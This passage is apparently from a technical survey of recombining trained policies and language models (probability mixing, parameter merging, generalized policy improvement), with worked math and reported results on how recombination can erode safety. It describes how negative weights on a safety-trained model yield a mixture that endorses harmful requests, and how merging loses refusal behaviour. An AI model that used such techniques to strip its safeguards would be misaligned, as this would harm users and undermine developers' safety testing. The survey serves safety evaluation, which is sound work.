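2(N − 1)gδ / (T s)

measured as the total probability that moves from some candidates to others. Here g is the steepest slope of the function that turns score differences into ratings, and s depends on the two smallest uncertainty estimates. With N = 7, T = 8, s = 1 and the bell-curve rule in the paper, an error of 0.1 moves at most 6% of the probability. Always choosing the highest score has no such limit, because a tiny error can reverse a near-tie.

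Random selection alone is enough to produce the stability that Karmakar and colleagues attribute to comparing candidates in pairs. A step in their proof shows that picking candidates with probabilities proportional to exp(score/T) moves at most δ/T of the probability, or 1.25% in this example, even without a tournament. Their implemented system also rescales the ratings before sampling, which the theorem doesn't cover and which can magnify small differences between nearly tied candidates. The stability result doesn't guarantee a minimum value, because a stable choice can still be a bad one.

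A larger Qwen model judged 840 responses per method for quality, safety and honesty. The harmonic mean of the three scores, which is low if any one of them is low, was 0.797 for Swiss-Knife and 0.750 for the unmodified model. Multi-objective decoding scored only 0.474 and refused 66.6% of the prompts. Its low score is weak evidence about the effect of mixing, because the helpfulness component alone, which is what the method uses when all the weight is on helpfulness, scored only 0.494.

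The weights also had little effect on Swiss-Knife's responses. Its score varied by 0.028 across seven weightings, about as much as the score of the unmodified model, which does not use the weights. The correlation between the requested weights and the qualities of the responses was 0.21 and not statistically significant. A developer can change the weights almost instantly, but Swiss-Knife generates only 2.13 tokens per second, compared with 24.5 for the unmodified model and 8.08 for multi-objective decoding.

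## Averaging the parameters of several models

Parameter merging averages the models' parameters into a single network, so the recombined policy takes no more compute to run than one component. Probability mixing has to run every component for each token. The merged models need the same architecture, so that every parameter has a counterpart in the others. Researchers have proved much less about parameter merging than about probability mixing or generalized policy improvement (GPI), and most of what they know about it comes from experiments.

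### Soups

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed merging as a cheap substitute for retraining under new reward weights. Their method works as follows:

1. Take one pretrained model and train a separate copy for each reward.
2. Average the copies: θ = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + …, where θ_i is the list of all parameters of component i and the coefficients λ_i are nonnegative and add up to 1.
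3. Set the coefficients equal to the reward weights, or try several sets and keep the one that scores best on validation examples.

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) applied this to personal preferences in *Personalized Soups*. They trained six versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, one for each preference in three opposing pairs: answers for an elementary school student or a PhD student, concise or thorough answers, and a friendly or unfriendly tone. Averaging one version from each pair gives eight combinations. With ten pairs, 20 trained models would give 1,024 combinations.

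GPT-4 compared the merged models with a single model that was trained on all eight combinations of preferences and given the relevant preferences in its prompt. The merged models won 53% of the comparisons that weren't ties. There were at most 400 comparisons, so the standard error is at least 2.5 percentage points and the result is close to even. Human judges favored the single model, which won 56% of the time. The merged models beat the original model with the preferences in its prompt, winning 55% of the time according to GPT-4 and 62.5% according to the human judges.

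### When the best policy is an average

Averaging will not necessarily work, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. Rame and colleagues state two working hypotheses. The weaker one is that, on every reward, the merged network scores at least the average of its components' scores. This would not guarantee a value floor. If two components score 1 and 0 under the new weights, an equal merge could score 0.5 and satisfy the hypothesis, but a value floor would require 1.

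The stronger hypothesis is that for every weighting of the rewards, some average of the components is a best policy among the networks that the same training procedure could produce. If this is true, the averages form a coverage set, and a developer only has to find the right coefficients.

Rame and colleagues prove the stronger hypothesis for rewards that fall with the squared distance from their peak:

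R_i(θ) = R_i(θ_i) − η_i‖θ − θ_i‖²

The number η_i sets how steeply reward i falls. Setting the slope of the weighted reward to zero gives the best parameters:

θ = (w₁η₁θ₁ + w₂η₂θ₂ + …) / (w₁η₁ + w₂η₂ + …)

The optimum is an average of the components, but its coefficients equal the reward weights only if all the rewards are equally steep. Suppose a model has a single parameter θ, and the rewards −θ² and −9(θ − 1)² each have a weight of 0.5. Component 1, at θ = 0, has a weighted reward of −4.5, and component 2, at θ = 1, has −0.5. The midpoint has −1.25, which is worse than component 2, while the best average, at θ = 0.9, has −0.45. Using the reward weights as coefficients can therefore give a result below the value floor even when the hypothesis is true.

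A real network has many parameters, and the rewards may differ in steepness from one parameter to the next, so no single set of coefficients is right for all of them. Rame and colleagues bound the resulting loss for two quadratic rewards, assuming that each parameter affects the rewards separately. Let M be the largest ratio between the two rewards' steepness in any parameter. If each component earns 1 on its own reward and 0 on the other, then under weights of w and 1 − w the best average falls short of the optimum by at most

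w²(1 − w)²(M − 1)² / (w(1 − w)(M − 1)² + M)

With equal weights, this is 0 for M = 1, 0.03 for M = 2 and 0.17 for M = 10. The best average earns 0.75 in this case, compared with 0.5 for either component.

Any smooth reward is nearly quadratic close to its peak, so the result should hold approximately if training moves the parameters only a short way from their shared starting point. The proof doesn't establish how far they can move, and a developer usually doesn't know M. The proof also assumes that every component has reached the peak of its own reward.

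### When averaging amounts to probability mixing

Shi and colleagues point out that merging components that differ only in a final linear layer is exactly the same as mixing their token probabilities. Such components all compute the same internal vector h for a given text, and component i multiplies h by its own matrix W_i to score each possible next token. The averaged matrix produces the average of these scores. Since token probabilities are proportional to the exponential of the scores, averaging the scores amounts to multiplying the probabilities. Like token-by-token mixing, the merged model therefore fails to account for how much the components will disagree later in the response.

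When all the parameters differ slightly, the merged network's outputs approximately match the average of the individual models' outputs. Rame and colleagues show that the gap shrinks with the square of the distance between the models' parameters. In their image captioning experiments, averaging the outputs worked better than averaging the parameters but took twice as much computation to run.

### Why there is no general guarantee

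Shi and colleagues prove that the stronger hypothesis can fail under the usual KL penalty. Their counterexample is a tiny two-layer network that chooses among three responses. The reference model gives all three the same probability, β is 1, and reward i is 1 for response i and 0 for the others. Component i is exactly optimal for reward i because it scores response i as 1 and the others as 0.

The network computes each score by multiplying a parameter in one layer by a parameter in the other. Merging scales both parameters by the coefficient λ_i, so the merged scores are λ₁², λ₂² and λ₃². For reward weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, the best policy has scores of t, t + 1/3 and t + 2/3 for some number t, so the coefficients must be the square roots of these scores. Since t can't be negative, the square roots add up to at least √(1/3) + √(2/3) ≈ 1.39. But coefficients must add up to 1, so no average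 of the three components is optimal.

In this example, the merged policy with coefficients equal to the reward weights has a penalized score only 0.005 below the best possible, while the best component scores 0.039 below it. The theorem rules out a general guarantee of optimality, but it is not evidence that merging works badly.

Another example from Shi and colleagues seems more troubling. In the attention layers of a language model, the query and key matrices affect the output only through their product. Reversing the sign of both leaves the model's behavior unchanged for every input, but it can ruin the average with another model. Suppose the query and key are single numbers, 2 and 3 in one model and 2.2 and 2.8 in another. Their averages are 2.1 and 2.9, with a product of 6.09, close to the original 6 and 6.16. If the first model's numbers are −2 and −3 instead, their product is still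 6, but the averages are 0.1 and −0.1, with a product of −0.01.

They tried this with two T5-large models, one trained for relevance and the other for factuality. Merging the original models worked about as well as multi-objective decoding. When they reversed signs in the last two layers of one model, merging did noticeably worse.

Ordinary training from a shared starting point is unlikely to reverse signs like this, so the experiment isn't a reason to expect failures in practice. But it shows that no guarantee about a merged model can be based on its components' behavior alone, because two models can give identical answers to every prompt and still produce different merges. GPI and probability mixing avoid this problem because they use only the components' values or probabilities.

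### Measured rewards

In many experiments, merging came close to retraining. Rame and colleagues trained one LLaMA-7B model to write complete summaries and another to write factually accurate ones. They then compared averages of the two models with models retrained for many reward weightings. They measured the area between each method's results and an ideal point, so lower is better. Merging scored 0.367 on news articles, against 0.340 for retraining, and 1.176 on Reddit posts, against 1.186. Merging still worked well after twice as much training.

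Averaging worked less well when rewards conflicted. Retraining did better than averaging for one pair of caption quality measures that were less alike, and merged image generators got worse when one of the rewards was inversely related to image quality. In another captioning test, adding a model trained on equal reward weights to the average improved the results, so the original averages had missed some better policies. Rame and colleagues expect merging to be less effective when rewards directly oppose each other.

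Even the weaker hypothesis can fail in practice. Shi and colleagues trained three versions of Mistral 7B for helpfulness, complexity and verbosity, and deliberately stopped training early to see how imperfect components combine. With equal weights, the scores were:

| Model | Helpfulness | Complexity | Verbosity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for helpfulness | 66.74 | 40.81 | 44.43 | 50.66 |
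| Trained for complexity | 65.54 | 40.96 | 44.86 | 50.45 |
| Trained for verbosity | 63.12 | 40.54 | 44.90 | 49.52 |
| Parameter merging | 65.85 | 39.45 | 41.93 | 49.08 |
| Multi-objective decoding | 67.29 | 41.31 | 45.59 | 51.40 |

The merged model was less complex and less verbose than all three components, and its mean was the lowest in the table. The differences are small for a test with 200 prompts, but the merged model also had the lowest mean when the components were trained with three other penalties. With one of these, its mean was 42.1, compared with 44.5 for the weakest component.

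Merging the helpful, harmless and humorous versions of Llama 2 gave a similar result. With equal weights, the merged model's average reward was 0.39, while the humorous model alone scored 0.66 and the harmless one 0.47. Multi-objective decoding, at 0.44, also scored below both of those models, which the theory allows because these scores leave out the KL penalty. Merging beat decoding at three of the ten mixed weightings tested.

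### Safety scores between two models

Average rewards don't reveal whether a merged model still avoids harmful output. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, measured this for merges of a pretrained base model with its instruction-tuned version. They were trying to reduce the overconfidence that post-training causes, but their results also show how safety changes between two sets of parameters. The table gives safety scores on ToxiGen, a data set about hate speech, where higher is better, and accuracy on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, where lower is better:

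| Share of tuned model | Gemma 3 12B, ToxiGen | Gemma 3 12B, WMDP | Qwen 2.5 7B, ToxiGen | Qwen 2.5 7B, WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 (tuned model) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

Hazardous knowledge hardly changed, but most of the safety gained on ToxiGen was lost once the parameters had moved a tenth of the way back to the base model. Gemma scored 58 at that point, but would have scored 82 if its score had changed in proportion to the parameters.

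Other tests showed little sign of this. At a share of 0.9, Gemma followed instructions almost as well as before (76.2% against 77.1%), and its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, rose from 39.8% to 41.4%. With equal shares, its MMLU-Pro accuracy was 44.1%, higher than either parent's, and its *calibration error*, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, was half the tuned model's. A developer choosing a merge by accuracy and calibration would probably pick one near equal shares, where the ToxiGen score was no better than the base model's.

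Hu and colleagues argue that the base model is a "safety floor", so any merge is at least as safe as the base model. Their results contradict this, because every merged version of Qwen scored below the base model's 60.3 on ToxiGen, with a minimum of 57.8. The difference is small, but a floor based on the parents' scores would rule it out.

### Restoring refusals by merging

Merging can also move a model back towards safer behavior. Training a chatbot on ordinary task data often makes it more likely to answer harmful requests. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, averaged each model trained this way with its earlier version. They tested three model families on reasoning, medical advice, programming and tool use. In many cases, the merged models complied with harmful requests about as rarely as the originals and kept or improved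 their performance on the new task.

In these experiments, task performance and safety changed smoothly as the coefficient varied, without the sudden drop seen in Gemma and Qwen. This may be because the training used small adapters and moved the parameters less than full post-training does, but the experiments don't test this. The models had at most 9 billion parameters, the training data were harmless, and the harmful requests were direct, with no attempts to trick the model into complying.

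Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, merge only the layers that seem to have become less safe:

1. For each layer, subtract the base model's parameters from the aligned model's. The difference serves as an estimate of the direction in which safety training moved that layer.
2. Project the change from task training onto this direction, and measure the *cosine similarity* between the change and its projection. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
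3. If the similarity is below a threshold, average the layer's change with the corresponding change in a model trained to respond safely to harmful requests. Leave the other layers alone.

After Llama 3.1 8B was trained on mathematics problems, its share of harmful responses on one test rose from 11.3% to 28.3%. SafeMERGE reduced it to 8.8% and kept the gain in mathematics. Merging the whole model with the original aligned version reduced it only to 13.5%. Across four models and two tasks, SafeMERGE made six of the eight resulting models safer on this test than they were before task training. SafeMERGE's extra safety data probably contributed to these results, since averaging with the original model alone adds no new safety training.

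The two exceptions were both versions of Llama 2. Their rate of harmful responses was 5.0% before task training. After merging, it was 7.5% for the mathematics model and 8.1% for the medical one. Djuhera and colleagues found that thresholds between 0.6 and 0.8 usually worked best, but no theorem connects a layer's cosine similarity to how often the model refuses, so a developer has to test the merged model itself.

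## How recombined behavior can leave the range that was tested

Developers usually test component policies one at a time. The *tested range* consists of the situations the components reached in these tests and how often each behavior occurred. A recombined policy can leave this range even when every premise of its theorem holds. It can reach situations that no component reached, or make a rare behavior common.

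### A new state with a guaranteed return

In the earlier example with states S, A and H, policy 1 goes from S to A and stops, while policy 2 ends the episode directly from S. Neither enters H, however often a developer tests them from S. Under weights of (0.5, 0.5), the recombined policy from generalized policy improvement (GPI) goes through A to H every time.

Both classic theorems hold here. The recombined policy earns 0.905, the most any policy can earn under these weights, while its components earn 0.545 and 0.5. So even a perfect guarantee about total reward doesn't restrict where the agent goes.

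Suppose entering H causes damage that no reward feature records. The stored values stay the same, so the agent still enters H, and testing each component policy from S doesn't reveal the damage. Testing policy 2 from A would reveal it, because policy 2 enters H from there. But the developer would have to think of testing from A, and a larger world may have a great many such states.

Measuring the damage doesn't necessarily keep the agent out of H. Suppose a third feature records one unit of damage for crossing into H, and the new weights penalize each unit by 0.2. The agent crosses on its second step, so the penalty lowers its return by 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, to 0.725, which is still more than 0.545 or 0.5. In A, crossing is worth 0.45 minus the penalty and stopping is worth 0.05, so the agent stops only if the penalty is above 0.4. Testing the components doesn't reveal this threshold, because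 their scores from S are the same for any penalty.

On the way to H, the agent takes policy 1's action in S and policy 2's action in A. GPI can also take an action that no component would choose in that state, as Barreto and colleagues point out in their work on the option keyboard. Suppose three actions each end the episode, with features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.8). Policy 1 always takes the first action and policy 2 always takes the second. Under equal weights, the first two actions are worth 0.5 each and the third is worth 0.8, so GPI takes the third. A monitor that compared each action with the components' choices would detect this, but it would miss the route to H, because each action on that route is one that some component would choose in the same state.

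### Values that no test has checked

The agent enters H because policy 2 stores a value of 0.905 for taking a in S and 0.45 for crossing in A. In tests from S, policy 2 does neither, and policy 1 takes a but then stops. The value floor assumes a limit on the error of every stored value, including those for actions that no component takes in testing, so good test scores don't establish that this assumption holds.

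An error in these values can greatly reduce the agent's reward. Suppose the penalty for damage is 1, but policy 2's stored features wrongly record no damage from crossing. The agent then values crossing at 0.45, when its true value is −0.55. It enters H and receives 0.005, while policy 1 would have received 0.545.

Values for untried actions tend to be too high when an agent learns from limited data. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* trained forward-backward representations on maze data sets of different sizes and quality. With smaller or poorer data sets, the predicted values rose even though the resulting policies earned little reward. Another test removed every leftward action from the data. The remaining data were enough to reach two goals, but the method overvalued the missing actions and reached neither. A *conservative* version, which lowers the estimated values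 of missing actions for every task, reached both.

Conservative estimates keep an agent close to its training data, which may cover more than the tests did. If policy 2 often crossed from A during training, a conservative estimate could still be accurate and the agent would enter H. If the data contained no crossings, the agent would probably stop in A, which would avoid the damage but lose the gain from recombination.

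Estimating accurate values for new behavior may require deliberately collecting data on it. In one task that Hunt and colleagues studied, the best recombined policy went to a target that neither component preferred. For the simulated arm and the jumping ball, ordinary exploration didn't provide enough experience of this target, so they trained an extra policy to go there and used its data. This worked because they knew in advance where the recombined policy should go.

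### How much mixing can amplify an output

Probability mixing can take an output that every component rarely produces and make it common. Suppose the weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. The mixture gives output y the probability

p(y) = p₁(y)^{w₁} · p₂(y)^{w₂} · … / Z

where the normalizer Z is the sum of these products over all possible outputs. Replacing each component's probability for y with the largest one can only increase the product. Since the exponents add up to 1, the result is just that largest probability, so

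p(y) ≤ max_i p_i(y) / Z

The same limit holds for a whole category of outputs, such as all responses that contain an insult. This follows from Hölder's inequality, a standard result about sums of products.

Z is at most 1, and when it is small, the limit allows a large increase. For example, suppose two models with equal weights choose among three outputs:

| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Product before rescaling | Mixture |
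|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9899 | 0.0001 | 0.00995 | 0.333 |
| Second | 0.0001 | 0.9899 | 0.00995 | 0.333 |
| Third | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.334 |

Z is 0.0299, so the third output rises from 1% to 33%, the maximum the limit allows. Choosing one of the two models at random for each response would have kept it at 1%.

If both models are optimal for their own rewards and share a reference model and a penalty β, the mixture is the exact optimum for the averaged reward, so this increase isn't an error in the mixing. Suppose the reference model gives all three outputs the same probability. Relative to the third output, model 1's reward is then about 4.6β higher for the first output and 4.6β lower for the second. Model 2's reward reverses these two differences. The averaged reward is therefore almost equal for all three outputs, and the optimal policy gives each about a third of the probability.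 It produces the third output 33 times as often as either model does alone, even if that output is harmful in a way that neither reward measures.

The starting probability can be much lower. If both models give the third output a probability of one in 10,000, and each gives the other's most likely output a probability of one in ten billion, recombining them raises the third output's probability to 83%. A developer who sampled 1,000 responses from each original model would have an 82% chance of never seeing that output.

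### Why disagreement matters

If the components are identical, Z is 1 and mixing amplifies nothing. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) show in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* that for two models with equal weights, Z is 1 minus their squared Hellinger distance. This distance is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outputs in common, and is 0.97 in the example.

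The squared Hellinger distance is never larger than the *total variation distance*, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the total variation distance between two models is only 1%, Z is at least 0.99, and mixing can make an output at most about 1.01 times as likely as it was under the model that gave it the higher probability. Mixing models that nearly agree on complete responses therefore can't make any response much more likely than it was under both models.

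However, small disagreements compound over a long response. If the models disagree enough to make Z equal to 0.99 at every token, regardless of the preceding tokens, then Z for a response of 1,000 tokens is about 0.00004. The limit then allows an output to become 23,000 times as likely, which is too loose to be useful for most purposes. Token-by-token mixing has a similar limit, with Z replaced by the product of the normalizers at each step.

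A developer can estimate Z for two equally weighted models before using the mixture by sampling responses from model 1 and averaging the square root of the ratio of model 2's probability to model 1's. A small sample will probably miss rare responses that contribute a lot to Z. The estimate is then too low and the calculated limit too high, so the error is usually on the cautious side.

Vyas and colleagues use the same arithmetic as a safeguard. They split a training set in two, so that each copyrighted work appears in only one half, and train a model on each half. Suppose each model reproduces a memorized work half the time and otherwise samples from a distribution that both have learned. Combining their probabilities for complete outputs in this way removes the memorized works and raises the shared distribution's portion of the output from 50% to 100%. This helps when only one component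 has the harmful behavior, but it makes the behavior more common when all the components have it at a low rate.

They also analyze a stricter rule, which takes the smaller of the two probabilities for each output and then rescales by dividing by their sum, Z. Under this rule, an output's probability is at most its smallest component probability divided by Z, so a low probability from one model suppresses the output more. But Z is also smaller, and dividing by a smaller Z raises every output's probability. In the example with three outputs, this rule raises the third output's probability to 98%.

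A limit that holds for one prompt also guarantees little across many prompts. For instance, an output with a 0.1% probability on each of 1,000 independent prompts has a 63% chance of appearing at least once. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) notes that Vyas and colleagues' definition of copyright protection guarantees nothing across many prompts, and proves that a model can satisfy the definition and still enable verbatim copying.

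### Negative weights

With negative weights, even the limit based on Z no longer holds. Suppose an output has a probability of 1% under model 1 and 0.01% under model 2, and treat all other outputs as a single alternative. Any mixture with nonnegative weights gives this output a probability of about 1% or less. With weights of 2 and −1, its product before rescaling is 0.01² / 0.0001 = 1, compared with 0.98 for the alternative, so its probability rises to about 50%. With weights of 5 and −4, its probability is nearly 100%.

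Shi and colleagues tried such weights on two models built from Alpaca 7B. One had learned from comparisons of which response was better, and the other from comparisons of which was safer. Higher scores are better in both columns:

| Weights (better, safer) | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | −8.26 | 7.28 |
| 2, −1 | −11.96 | 7.45 |
| 3, −2 | −13.47 | 8.59 |
| 4, −3 | −13.78 | 8.68 |
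| 5, −4 | −14.88 | 7.49 |

Harmlessness fell at every step. At the last weighting, helpfulness was close to its starting value, so a developer who tracked only helpfulness would have noticed little. Asked how to burn down a house, the mixture at that weighting responded enthusiastically. Averaging the models' parameters with the same weights produced a single word repeated over and over.

Shi and colleagues conclude that training a model for a reward also teaches it what the opposite reward would favor, so one can get unsafe behavior without training an unsafe model. A component trained for safety can make a mixture less safe if its weight is negative. The closed form still holds, because it only requires the weights to add up to 1. If the components are optimal, the mixture of whole responses is the optimal policy for a reward that penalizes safety.

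GPI's value floor also holds for negative weights. If the only nonzero weight is −1 on a safety feature, the theorem guarantees that the recombined policy is at least as unsafe, as measured by that feature, as the least safe component. For probability mixing, a developer can restore the limit by rejecting negative weights. This isn't always practical for GPI, because negative weights are also the natural way to penalize things like fuel use.

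### Safe parts and unsafe combinations

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that combining safe components can give an unsafe system. In its model, an agent has a set of capabilities, and rules specify which capabilities together make another one available. A set is safe if applying the rules never leads to a forbidden capability. The proof needs only one rule: capabilities u₁ and u₂ together give the forbidden capability f. An agent with only u₁ is safe, and so is one with only u₂, but the two agents combined can reach f. Spera acknowledges that this was already known in logic and computer security, and presents the contribution as a precise account of it for AI agents.

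In Spera's model, agents pool their capabilities, so the combined system can do things that neither agent could do alone. The model has no rewards, weights or probabilities. By contrast, when policies are recombined under new reward weights, the available actions stay the same and only the choice among them changes. Both policies in the three-state example could enter H at any time.

The route to H still has a similar structure, because it requires both policy 1's move to A and policy 2's crossing from there. The rise from 1% to 33% doesn't fit this pattern, because each model already produces the output on its own. Spera's theorem therefore supports the point that testing parts separately isn't enough, but it doesn't cover every way a recombined policy can surprise its developer.

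A developer who knows all the rules can quickly check a particular combination by applying the rules until they add nothing new. The same check can decide whether a set is *minimally unsafe*, meaning that it is unsafe but removing any one capability makes it safe. The developer runs the check on the full set and then on each set with one capability removed. This conflicts with Spera's statement that the decision is coNP-complete, and so presumably infeasible for large systems. Listing all the minimally unsafe sets can take very long, because there may be exponentially many. Of 900 recorded tasks in which AI systems used several tools, 42.6% included a step that required two or more capabilities at once. This suggests that such dependencies are common, but not that they are often dangerous.

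Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, measured how often individually safe updates to an agent's *harness* become unsafe when combined. The harness is the memory, instructions, skills and tools around a language model. In their example, one update adds Bob to a group that may access bank accounts, and another adds a bank account to the agent's memory. Either update alone is harmless, but together they give Bob access to the account.

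For each pair of updates, the researchers tested the agent with neither update, with each one alone, and with both. They counted a pair only if the agent was safe in the first three tests and each update left it as useful as before. The language model, Qwen3-32B, stayed the same throughout, and nobody designed the updates to cause harm:

| Benchmark | Eligible pairs | Unsafe together | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
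| AgentDojo (banking tasks) | 157 | 22 | 14.01% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 | 18.18% |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 | 1.53% |

Overall, 43 of 1,411 pairs of updates (about 3%) became unsafe. The rate depends heavily on which pairs the researchers included, and Agent Security Bench covered a much broader range of pairs. The researchers also found 18 groups of three updates that were unsafe even though each update and each pair within the group was safe, so testing all pairs would have missed these failures.

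These experiments changed an agent's harness, not its reward weights, so the rates don't carry over to recombined policies. The experiments are still evidence that safe parts can interact badly without an attacker, and that most combinations don't.

### When new behavior is the purpose

Researchers often recombine policies to get new behavior. In the three-state example, the agent's entire gain over its components comes from entering H. Barreto and colleagues call the skills produced by the option keyboard "truly novel" and see this as an advantage. When their simulated robot had to walk in one of its three trained directions, it relied mostly on the skill for that direction, but combined skills were crucial for the directions in between.

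New behavior can also serve the task well. In Hunt and colleagues' experiments with a simulated ant, GPI almost always led the ant to the best target, which neither component favored. But when the two tasks had separate targets and nothing in common, multiplying the policies led the ant to a place between the targets, where it earned little reward. The developers could recognize this failure because the reward measured it.

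Results like these are good evidence that recombination can produce useful new behavior, but weaker evidence that the behavior is usually harmless. The simulated tasks had few side effects, and the experimenters judged success mainly by the reward. Language models are harder to judge by reward, because a response can be harmful in many ways that no reward feature records. New behavior can also be better in one respect and worse in another. For example, when Shi and colleagues mixed three models equally, the mixture beat all three on one reasoning test but did worse than all three on coding.

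Testing the recombined policy itself can quickly find many of these changes. One run from S shows that the agent enters H, and ten samples from the mixture have a 98% chance of including the output whose probability rose from 1% to 33%. The developer still has to recognize the harm. The results also apply only to the weights and prompts tested, because different weights can lead to a different route and each prompt has its own Z.

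## Guarantees on constraints, risk and nearby weights

A developer who knows which harm to avoid can set a limit on it, rather than give it a negative weight and hope no reward outweighs the penalty. A developer can also penalize returns that vary a lot from run to run, or rely on similar weights producing similar behavior. These approaches address behavior more directly than a guarantee about average reward, but they require their own assumptions.

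### A separate limit on damage

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features*, extend GPI to tasks with both a reward and a limit on some cost, such as damage. Reward and damage are weighted sums of the same features, so the stored successor features give each component's expected return Q_i and its expected discounted damage D_i. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

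max_i [Q_i(s, a) − λ D_i(s, a)]

The number λ is a price for each unit of damage. To find a price that suits a limit b, the agent repeats two steps:

1. Find the stored policy with the highest return minus λ times its damage.
2. Raise λ if that policy's damage is above b. Otherwise lower λ, but not below zero.

Feng and colleagues prove that λ converges to the correct value for mixtures of the stored policies if the adjustments to λ shrink at a suitable rate and some mixture meets the limit. Their formula for the second step uses the reward where it should use the cost, apparently by mistake.

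A multiplier λ that is right for the stored policies can be wrong for the recombined one. In the three-state example with weights of (0.5, 0.5), suppose entering H causes one unit of damage and expected discounted damage is limited to 0.45. Neither stored policy enters H from S, so λ stays at zero. GPI then enters H in every run, and its expected discounted damage is 0.9, twice the limit.

Feng and colleagues re-estimate λ as the agent moves, which helps here. Policy 2 crosses from A, so λ rises to 0.4 there, making crossing and stopping equally valuable. The best policy under the limit crosses in half of all runs, with a return of 0.725. But the agent always takes the action with the highest value, so a tiny error in λ determines whether it always crosses or never does. Each new estimate also applies the whole limit to the remaining steps, without counting earlier damage.

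Their main theorem bounds return minus λ times damage, but not the damage itself. The bound grows with the distance between the tasks' reward weights, the distance between their cost weights when scaled by λ, and the errors in λ and the stored values. With λ = 0.4, the route through H and the route that stops in A both score 0.545 after the penalty, so a policy can get a perfect score and still cause damage of 0.9.

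The ordinary GPI theorem does give a cap on damage if λ is the same in every state. The recombined policy's penalized score is then at least as high as any component's, and rearranging this gives

damage ≤ component's damage + (extra return over that component)/λ

In the example, policy 1 causes no damage and earns 0.545, and no policy earns more than 0.905. A penalty of 0.8 per unit of damage therefore keeps damage to at most (0.905 − 0.545)/0.8 = 0.45. The agent stops in A and causes none, but it earns 0.18 less than the best policy under the limit. Estimation errors can raise this bound by up to 2ε(1 + 1/λ)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, that is another 0.45, so the bound is only useful if the stored values are very accurate.

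Feng and colleagues tested their method on a four-room grid with traps, a simulated two-joint arm, and a robot moving among unsafe zones. It generally had the fewest failures. On the grid, estimating λ led to fewer failures than fixing it at 0 or 1, and frequent estimates worked better than occasional ones. Without GPI, the agent failed about as often but collected less reward, so λ seems to account for the safety and GPI for the additional reward. Many of the remaining failures came from random exploration. When they turned exploration off after 64 of the 128 tasks, the agent almost stopped failing.

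### Prices that respond to past behavior

Some constraints can't be enforced by any fixed reward weights. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a base and two regions. The agent must spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. From a region it can stay or return to the base, and from the base it must go to one of the regions. Choosing between the available moves with equal probability solves the problem. But any fixed weighting of the three places either favors policies that miss a requirement or makes all policies equally good, so maximizing the weighted reward can't single out the right one.

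They solve this by training a policy that takes the weight on each requirement as input, and by adjusting those weights while the agent acts. If the agent has spent too little time in a region, the reward for being there rises. They prove that the agent then meets every requirement in the long run with probability one, and that its reward is nearly the best possible if the adjustments are small. The proof requires an optimal policy for every setting of the weights, which recombination doesn't generally provide. It also concerns averages over an endless run, so it doesn't rule out serious damage early on.

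Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, deal with costs that change after training. Their agent, SafeDSR, uses one set of successor features with separate weights for reward and cost. If obstacles move, it can refit the cost weights without relearning everything else. During training, it raises λ after an episode that exceeds the cost budget and lowers it after one that doesn't.

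In a simulated maze with two rooms, SafeDSR eventually reached the goal within its budget in over 60% of episodes, and with three rooms in over 30%. No other method did this consistently, but SafeDSR was tuned for the task while most of the others ran with default settings. In a single room, two established methods did better, succeeding in over 80% of episodes compared with about 70% for SafeDSR. SafeDSR could still navigate the maze after the experimenters swapped most of the forbidden and permitted areas. However, an agent that has learned to avoid an area has poor features for it, and further training sometimes made the problem worse unless the network had first seen observations from the whole maze. These experiments don't establish a guarantee.

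*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) describes a decoding method for language models that maximizes one reward while keeping others above chosen thresholds. Its objective is strongly convex, so there is a single best distribution over next tokens, and a tie like the one between crossing and stopping cannot occur. The multipliers that enforce these thresholds can differ at every prefix, and according to the paper, finding them exactly by repeated updates during text generation takes too much computation.

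### Penalizing variable returns

A limit on expected damage ignores how much the damage varies from run to run. Gimelfarb, Sanner and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Aware Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Successor Features*, take this variation into account by replacing the expected return with the *entropic utility*:

U(R) = (1/β) log E[exp(βR)]

R is the return of a single run, and a negative β makes the agent risk-averse. For small β, the utility is approximately the average return plus β/2 times its variance. Suppose the return is minus the damage. With β = −0.1, one unit of damage in every run has a utility of −1, and ten units in one run out of ten have a utility of −1.59. With β = −1, the utility of the second case falls to −7.70.

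If the agent applies GPI to these utilities, the value floor still holds. With T steps left and stored utilities accurate to within ε, the recombined policy's utility is at least the highest component utility minus 2Tε. The original proof still works because the utility can be calculated backwards one step at a time, and improving later steps never lowers the utility of earlier ones. A distance bound of 2T(δ + ε) also holds, where δ is the largest difference in reward between the new task and the nearest component's task.

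The stored values must account for risk. Gimelfarb and colleagues show this in a small grid with two kinds of traps. Both component policies were risk-averse and optimal for their own tasks, but GPI still chose a needlessly dangerous route when it used their expected returns. When it used their utilities instead, it found the best risk-averse route, which combined parts of both policies.

This value floor also limits how often a run can go badly. By Markov's inequality, for negative β,

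P(R ≤ x) ≤ exp(−|β|(U − x))

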